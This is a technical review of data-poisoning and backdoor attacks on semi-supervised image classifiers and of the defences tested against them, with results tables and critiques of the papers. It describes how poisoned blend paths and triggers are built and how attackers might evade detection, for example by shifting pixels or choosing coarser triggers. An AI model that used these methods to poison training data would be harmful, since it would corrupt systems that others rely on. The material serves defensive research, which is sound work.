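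Clean accuracy must eventually fall if the attacker wants enough separate images misclassified. Causing errors on 500 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would lower accuracy by 5 points, unless the model improved on the others. With 50 blends for each image, the attack would also need 25,000 poisoned images, half the size of the training set.

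## Can the poisoned images be found or made harmless?

A victim can find the images in Carlini's basic attack fairly reliably, because a path of blended images leaves clear signs in both the data and the model's predictions. Backdoors are harder to stop. Most defences from supervised learning did little against the grid trigger in tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues. Two newer defences cut its success rate to a few percent or less in most cases, but they often reduced the model's accuracy somewhat, and their developers didn't test them on blended images.

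### Finding a path in the data

Carlini considers two general defences and finds neither well suited to this attack. Fine-tuning the finished model on clean labeled images might erase the wrong label, but the victim has few such images. Differentially private training limits how much any one image can change the model, but this protection weakens exponentially as the attacker adds images. It therefore works only against a handful, and an interpolation path has 50 or more.

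His own defences instead pick out a small set of suspicious images, which the victim can delete or have a person check. Checking is much easier than labeling because the person only has to decide, for example, whether a picture looks anything like a dog, not which of a hundred breeds it shows.

The simplest search uses the fact that straight blends lie on a line. If u, v and w are three images from the same path, with v between the other two, then some number t between 0 and 1 satisfies

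v = (1 − t) · u + t · w

The same t must work for all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, so unrelated photographs practically never pass this test. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, only about one random triple in a billion contains only poisoned images, but a computer can check triples very quickly. Carlini's search found the poison in under ten minutes on one graphics card. The search can't find blends made with an image generator, because those don't lie on a line.

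Clustering works against more kinds of interpolation path. It groups images by pixel-by-pixel distance. Neighbouring blends are nearly identical, so they fall into one large group, and deleting the largest group stopped the attack.

An attacker can get around a defence based on pixel distances by shifting each blended image a few pixels or changing its colours slightly. This makes the distances large, but training teaches the model to ignore such changes, so the label could probably still spread. Carlini expects that each better distance measure would only lead to another evasion.

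### Following the label as it spreads

Carlini's third defence looks at the training process and not at the pixels. An ordinary unlabeled image is influenced by many others to a similar degree, while a blend on a path is influenced mostly by its neighbours on the path. If one image influences another, a change in the model's prediction for the first should be followed by a similar change for the second. The defence looks for such pairs in four steps:

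1. After every epoch k, record the model's list of class probabilities f_k(u) for each unlabeled image u.
2. Compute how much each prediction changed by the next epoch: d_u(k) = f_{k+1}(u) − f_k(u).
3. Compare the changes for image u with the changes for image v one epoch later: Influence(u, v) = Σ_k ‖d_u(k) − d_v(k + 1)‖².
4. For each image, average the five lowest values from step 3.

The name "influence" is misleading, because the sum measures a difference and a *low* value means a strong influence. (Carlini's printed formula also ends with one raw prediction in place of a change, which is probably a misprint.)

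The table gives an invented example with two neighbouring blends and an ordinary deer photograph, using only the probability of "bird".

| Image | Probability of "bird" after five epochs | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| First blend | 0.10, 0.50, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | +0.40, +0.40, 0, 0 |
| Second blend | 0.10, 0.10, 0.50, 0.90, 0.90 | 0, +0.40, +0.40, 0 |
| Ordinary deer | 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | +0.10, −0.10, 0, 0 |

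The first three changes for the first blend are the same as the last three for the second, so the sum is 0. The last three changes for the deer are −0.10, 0 and 0, and the sum is 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41.

The method completely separated poisoned images from clean ones. In a FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels and 0.2% of the unlabeled set poisoned, clean images had an average score of about 0.02. Every poisoned image scored below 0.0002, with a mean of 0.00003. Carlini got similar results in eight more runs, which covered FixMatch and MixMatch on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Averaging over any number of neighbours from two to ten worked about equally well.

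When the attack failed, the defence still flagged every poisoned image, but also 0.1% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10 that is about 50 photographs, few enough for a person to look through. Deleting them had no significant effect on clean accuracy. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of other photographs. Near-duplicates influence each other strongly because they are so similar, and removing them does a model little harm.

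The main drawback is time, because the victim has to train once to find the poison and again without it. For FixMatch on CIFAR-10, that takes about 40 GPU-hours instead of 20. Comparing every image with every other takes 2.5 billion comparisons for 50,000 images, which is manageable. A billion scraped photographs would require 10¹⁸, so a victim with that much data would need a faster, approximate search.

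The defence might also work less well with foundation models. If the model already classifies most clean images correctly in the first epoch, its predictions for them hardly change afterwards. Two images whose predictions don't change have a difference of zero, so many clean images could score as low as the poisoned ones. Nobody seems to have tested this. Nobody seems to have tried to build a path that evades the defence either, though Carlini expects that someone will.

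It is also unclear whether the method would catch backdoors. In the grid attack, the model recognises each poisoned horse as a horse, so its label doesn't depend on other poisoned images. The method seems more likely to catch blended images with a trigger. In Connor and Emanuele's perturbation attack, the model became confident in the desired class for nearly all the poisoned images at almost the same time, even those it had confidently placed in another class. Their blended images behaved similarly. But Carlini's formula compares changes one epoch apart, so a defender might have to compare changes within the same epoch instead.

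Connor and Emanuele suggest the simpler defence of dropping images whose pseudo-labels change rapidly. This could remove the ambiguous images that strengthen the trigger, but it might also remove clean images that are hard to classify. They didn't test this or any other defence on their blends.

### Older defences against the grid trigger

Many defences for supervised learning need labels that a semi-supervised victim doesn't have. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, for example, look for an odd subgroup among the images that share a training label. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore tried five defences that don't depend on the learning algorithm, with the grid trigger on 0.2% of the training data. Four of them try to produce a clean model:

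- Fine-tuning trains the finished model a little longer on the labeled images.
- Fine-pruning first removes the parts of the last convolutional layer that clean images don't activate, then fine-tunes.
- Distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activations.
- Anti-backdoor learning looks for images whose loss falls unusually fast early in training, and later trains the model to unlearn them.

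The table shows the attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, FixMatch | CIFAR-10, ReMixMatch | SVHN, FixMatch | SVHN, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% (93.5%) | 84.3% (90.6%) | 97.1% (94.5%) | 83.7% (93.2%) |
| Fine-tuning | 81.5% (92.9%) | 76.8% (90.7%) | 95.2% (93.4%) | 79.4% (92.1%) |
| Fine-pruning | 82.6% (91.7%) | 81.8% (88.9%) | 98.1% (95.1%) | 80.8% (92.8%) |
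| Distillation | 64.0% (88.4%) | 61.3% (87.1%) | 92.1% (82.3%) | 80.4% (84.3%) |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 89.3% (93.2%) | 86.1% (90.0%) | 97.1% (94.0%) | 84.1% (93.1%) |

Distillation did best, but on CIFAR-10 with FixMatch the backdoor still worked on 64% of triggered images, and the model lost 5 points of clean accuracy. On SVHN, the model lost 9 to 12 points and distillation gave almost no protection. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that fine-tuning on SVHN didn't produce a good copy of the model for the distilled model to learn from. Pruning failed because the backdoor isn't confined to a few unused neurons. With FixMatch on SVHN, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time after they removed 80% of the neurons.

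Anti-backdoor learning relies on the loss dropping first on poisoned images, which happens in supervised learning because a model fits a simple trigger quickly. It fails on semi-supervised methods such as FixMatch, which measures its loss on strongly altered copies of the images. These alterations keep the loss about equally high for poisoned and clean images.

The fifth defence, STRIP, leaves the backdoor in place and tries to catch triggered images when someone submits them. It heavily distorts each input in several ways and checks whether the model's prediction changes. A prediction that stays the same suggests that a trigger controls it. STRIP caught over 90% of triggered images with FixMatch on SVHN but failed in the other three settings. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that it works only when the backdoor is very strong.

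*Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* contradicts part of this. It also tested the grid with FixMatch on CIFAR-10, and found that fine-tuning cut the grid's success rate from 97.5% to 3.6% and distillation cut it to 3.3%. Each lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Pruning left the success rate at 95.0%.

The amount of clean data might explain the difference. The paper gives these defences "5% of the labeled data", which would be only five images if it means FixMatch's 100 labels, or 2,500 if it means a fully labeled CIFAR-10. But *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* used 4,000 labels and still measured 86.5% attack success after fine-tuning and 59.8% after distillation, so extra labels can't be the whole explanation. The learning rate may matter too, since a high one erases more of what the model has learned, both useful and harmful.

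For each of the four older defences, *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* reports exactly the same STL-10 results for two different triggers, which suggests a copying error. It is therefore still unknown how well fine-tuning, the least demanding defence, works against the grid.

### UPure: noise in the fine detail

*Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks* proposes UPure, a defence that alters every unlabeled image before training, so the victim doesn't have to find the poisoned ones. UPure uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness across the picture to fast changes between neighbouring pixels. The grid is mostly in the fast waves, which affect shapes less than the slow ones do.

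For example, a row of pixels with brightness 100, 130, 100 and 130 is a steady 115 plus a rapid alternation of 15 up and down. If the 130s come from a grid that brightens every second pixel by 30, removing the alternation removes the grid and leaves an even grey. UPure alters the 16-by-16 block of fastest waves, which is a quarter of the waves in a CIFAR-10 image. Its developers tried setting this block to zero, replacing it with the block from a labeled image, and adding random noise to it. They chose noise because it gave the best balance of security and accuracy.

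The table shows the results against the grid on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 98.1% → 0.2% | 92.7% → 87.6% |
| ReMixMatch | 83.7% → 29.6% | 87.9% → 85.3% |
| UDA | 98.1% → 0.0% | 92.8% → 90.9% |
| FixMatch | 97.5% → 0.0% | 92.8% → 91.1% |
| FlexMatch | 97.2% → 0.0% | 94.4% → 93.7% |

UPure works least well with ReMixMatch, which also lost 11 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, although the backdoor almost disappeared. The paper lists ReMixMatch's step for balancing its predictions across classes as the suspected cause. UPure may also reduce FixMatch's accuracy by more than the table shows, because FixMatch with UPure reached only 88.0% accuracy on data that contained no poison.

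These success rates are surprisingly low for such a small change to the images. The paper reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 45.4 decibels between the original and altered images, or a typical change of about 1.4 brightness levels. The grid changes pixels by 30 levels, so the model should still be able to detect it easily. The paper's proof doesn't explain the low rates, because it counts a trigger as broken once the noise has changed enough of the waves, regardless of how much it changed them.

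The zeros are also odd because they are lower than the rate for a model trained on clean data. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* reports in its supplement that a FixMatch model trained with UPure on unpoisoned data gave the attacker's target label to 0.33% of triggered images by mistake. Perhaps the noise caused some triggered horse images to get other pseudo-labels, so the poisoned model learned to treat the grid as evidence against "horse".

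A model can also misclassify triggered images even when the attack success rate is low. With UDA, accuracy was 93.6% on clean images and 77.5% on triggered ones. That drop might be enough for an attacker who only wants to get a picture past a filter.

UPure's tests covered the grid trigger and a less visible frequency trigger, whose success rate it also reduced to 0%. The paper explicitly leaves out Carlini's attack because that attack targets a single image.

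### Blurring, elimination and mixing

*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* combines three steps. The first slightly blurs all training images with a Gaussian filter, which weakens fine patterns like the grid by averaging each pixel with its neighbours.

The second changes what the model learns from unlabeled images early in training, when backdoors usually form. Instead of learning that an image *is* a horse, the model learns which classes it is *not*. For each class j, the program marks the image as "not j" with probability

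(1 − p_j) · σ

where p_j is the model's probability for that class and σ is the share of unlabeled images on which the weak and strong copies get the same prediction. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model gives a triggered horse a probability of 0.6 for "horse" and almost zero for "truck". The program then marks it "not a truck" half the time and "not a horse" a fifth of the time. To link the grid to "horse", the model has to rule out nine other classes, which should be harder than learning one direct connection.

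The third step, mixing unlabeled images with labeled ones, comes later in training. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* tested each step separately against the grid, using FixMatch. The table again shows attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Steps used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% (94.2%) | 91.8% (71.1%) |
| Blurring | 8.9% (92.6%) | 11.2% (59.4%) |
| Learning by elimination | 1.2% (86.4%) | 0.2% (53.1%) |
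| Mixing | 26.7% (93.9%) | 53.8% (70.4%) |
| Blurring and mixing | 5.7% (93.1%) | 12.4% (65.9%) |
| All three | 2.5% (93.4%) | 3.2% (65.4%) |

Elimination stops the backdoor most completely but lowers accuracy the most, and mixing recovers much of the loss. With the defence, clean accuracy stayed roughly the same on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 but fell by 5.7 points on CIFAR-100, even though the abstract says that the defence doesn't sacrifice it.

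The defence reduces accuracy more when labels are scarce. Models trained with it reached 93.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, 86.4% with 250 and 78.1% with 40, while FixMatch without any defence can reach about 95% with 250. A victim with 4,000 labels gets good protection with little loss of accuracy, but the loss is large with 40 labels, when the victim depends most on unlabeled data. Heavy poisoning also weakens the defence. When the attacker put the grid on every image of one CIFAR-100 class, which is 1% of the dataset, the attack succeeded 21.3% of the time.

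The paper tested five attacks, none of which used interpolation. Three (the four-square trigger, Narcissus and DeHiB) had mostly failed even without a defence, so the evidence comes mainly from the other two, the grid and the frequency trigger.

Reports differ on how much blurring alone lowers accuracy. It lowered FixMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 points in the table above, but by 28 points, from 92.8% to 64.8%, in the UPure supplement. In the UPure experiment, the model learned from sharp labeled images and blurred unlabeled ones, and it had 100 labels instead of 4,000. Either difference could have made the drop larger, as could a stronger filter.

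A victim may also get some protection by starting from a pretrained model. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* trained one model from scratch and another from weights learned on clean ImageNet photographs, with 100 grid images in the data. The grid attack was much less successful against the pretrained model, especially in the first 100,000 steps. However, Connor and Emanuele report that their perturbation attack remained highly effective against pretrained networks. This may be because they usually poisoned 1% of the data, five times the share used in the grid experiment.

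### Would these defences stop a path of blends?

Blurring probably wouldn't stop Carlini's attack. A Gaussian filter F is linear, which means that blurring a blend gives the same result as blending two blurred photographs:

F((1 − α)x′ + αx*) = (1 − α)F(x′) + αF(x*)

The blurred images therefore still form a straight path from the source to the target. Blurring also tends to bring neighbouring images on the path closer together, because it removes some of their differences. The same equation holds for the version of UPure that sets the highest frequencies to zero.

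UPure's noise would widen the gaps between neighbouring blends, but not by much. In the earlier example, neighbouring blends differ by 1.6 brightness levels, and adding separate noise of 1.4 levels to each raises the difference to about 2.5. Carlini's attack tolerated small amounts of noise.

Learning by elimination has a better chance of stopping the attack. It delays the ordinary pseudo-labels that spread "bird" along the path, and by the time they start, the model may already be confident that the target is a deer. But the label might also spread by elimination, if the model rules out every class except "bird" for one blend after another. Eight runs with Carlini's standard path would be a first test.

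The blended photographs in Connor and Emanuele's backdoor attack would also survive blurring, so whether blurring stops the attack would depend on the trigger. A light blur can erase a pattern of single pixels but leaves a solid patch several pixels wide mostly intact.

### Defences that delete suspicious labels

Some defenses for fully labeled data use semi-supervised learning. They keep the labels that seem trustworthy, remove the rest, and use the images that lost their labels as unlabeled data. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) first learns visual features without labels, then does this. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) starts with ten trusted images per class and gradually adds others whose labels fit the model's predictions. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the second method cut the attacks' average success rate from 99.4%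 to 1.1%, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.3%.

Deleting suspicious labels works well if the poison relies on a false label. Once the program deletes the label "bird" from a truck with a trigger, the model can classify it correctly as a truck. But deleting the label from a horse with a grid achieves nothing, because the model will classify it as a horse anyway. Deleting labels could even help an attack that uses a path of blended images. The program would probably flag the odd images in the middle and delete their labels, but keep the label on the clear bird at the start, which would create the conditions that Carlini's attack needs.

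Zhu, Wang and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*. Their defence also trains a second model to recognise triggers. When they added ordinary semi-supervised training, the success rate fell for two of five attacks but rose slightly for the other three, for example from 2.1% to 3.3% for an attack that perturbs images of the desired class. The partly poisoned model had again given some triggered images the desired label. Subtracting the second model's prediction from each pseudo-label reduced the success rate of all five attacks to about 1% or less.

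*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* reduced the attack success rate of the same perturbed images from 99.9% to 0.9%, which is also evidence that such defences can stop poison with correct labels. The images closely resemble those in Connor and Emanuele's perturbation attack, which works well on unlabeled data. One likely reason the defence succeeds here is that the model has far more trusted labels than the 40 or 100 in many semi-supervised experiments, so it learns what the class looks like before it learns the trigger.

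However, more labels may not help against a path. In Carlini's tests on CIFAR-10, extra labels protected MixMatch but not FixMatch. The splitting defence uses MixMatch by default, so it might resist a path but fail against the same one if the victim switched to FixMatch. None of these papers tested a path, the grid or any other poison designed for unlabeled data.

### Attackers who know the defence

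The best evidence on evasion comes from Feng and Li, who tested their computed patterns against five defences, including STRIP, fine-pruning and DePuD, a detector made for semi-supervised learning. DePuD trains a simple model to distinguish labeled images from unlabeled ones. A trigger appears only in the unlabeled set, so the model gives any image containing one a probability near 1 of being unlabeled. This exposed the square trigger in CLB, the attack that first blends or perturbs the photographs. The model missed Feng and Li's fainter patterns, and their poisoned images overlapped almost completely with clean ones. They report that their attack also got past the other four defences.

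Of these tests, the one on CLB comes closest to testing a defence against blended images with a trigger, but DePuD detected the square, not the blending. DePuD is also unreliable against the grid. In the UPure paper's tests with FixMatch, DePuD cut the grid attack's success rate to under 1% on SVHN, STL-10 and CIFAR-100 but left it at 94.6% on CIFAR-10.

UPure and *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* both rely on the trigger being a fine, repeating pattern, so an attacker who knows about either defense could try a coarser one. The attacker would probably have to poison more images, since solid squares have worked well only at higher poisoning rates. Learning by elimination might still stop a coarser trigger, because it doesn't depend on the pattern's shape.

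No such evasion, and no new defence for semi-supervised learning, seems to have appeared in 2026. Recent work instead concerns models that learn without labels. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training objective and can tune the poison to them. UPure and *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* have not yet been tested against this kind of attacker. *DEFUSE* (2026), a defence, checks inputs to an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of features. It uses an image generator to rebuild the picture from those features and compares the meaning of the two pictures. If a truck with a trigger is rebuilt as a horse, the input is suspicious.

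This could help someone who downloads an encoder that may contain a backdoor. It wouldn't help if the encoder is clean and the poison affects only a small classifier trained on top of it, because the encoder would still produce the features of a truck.
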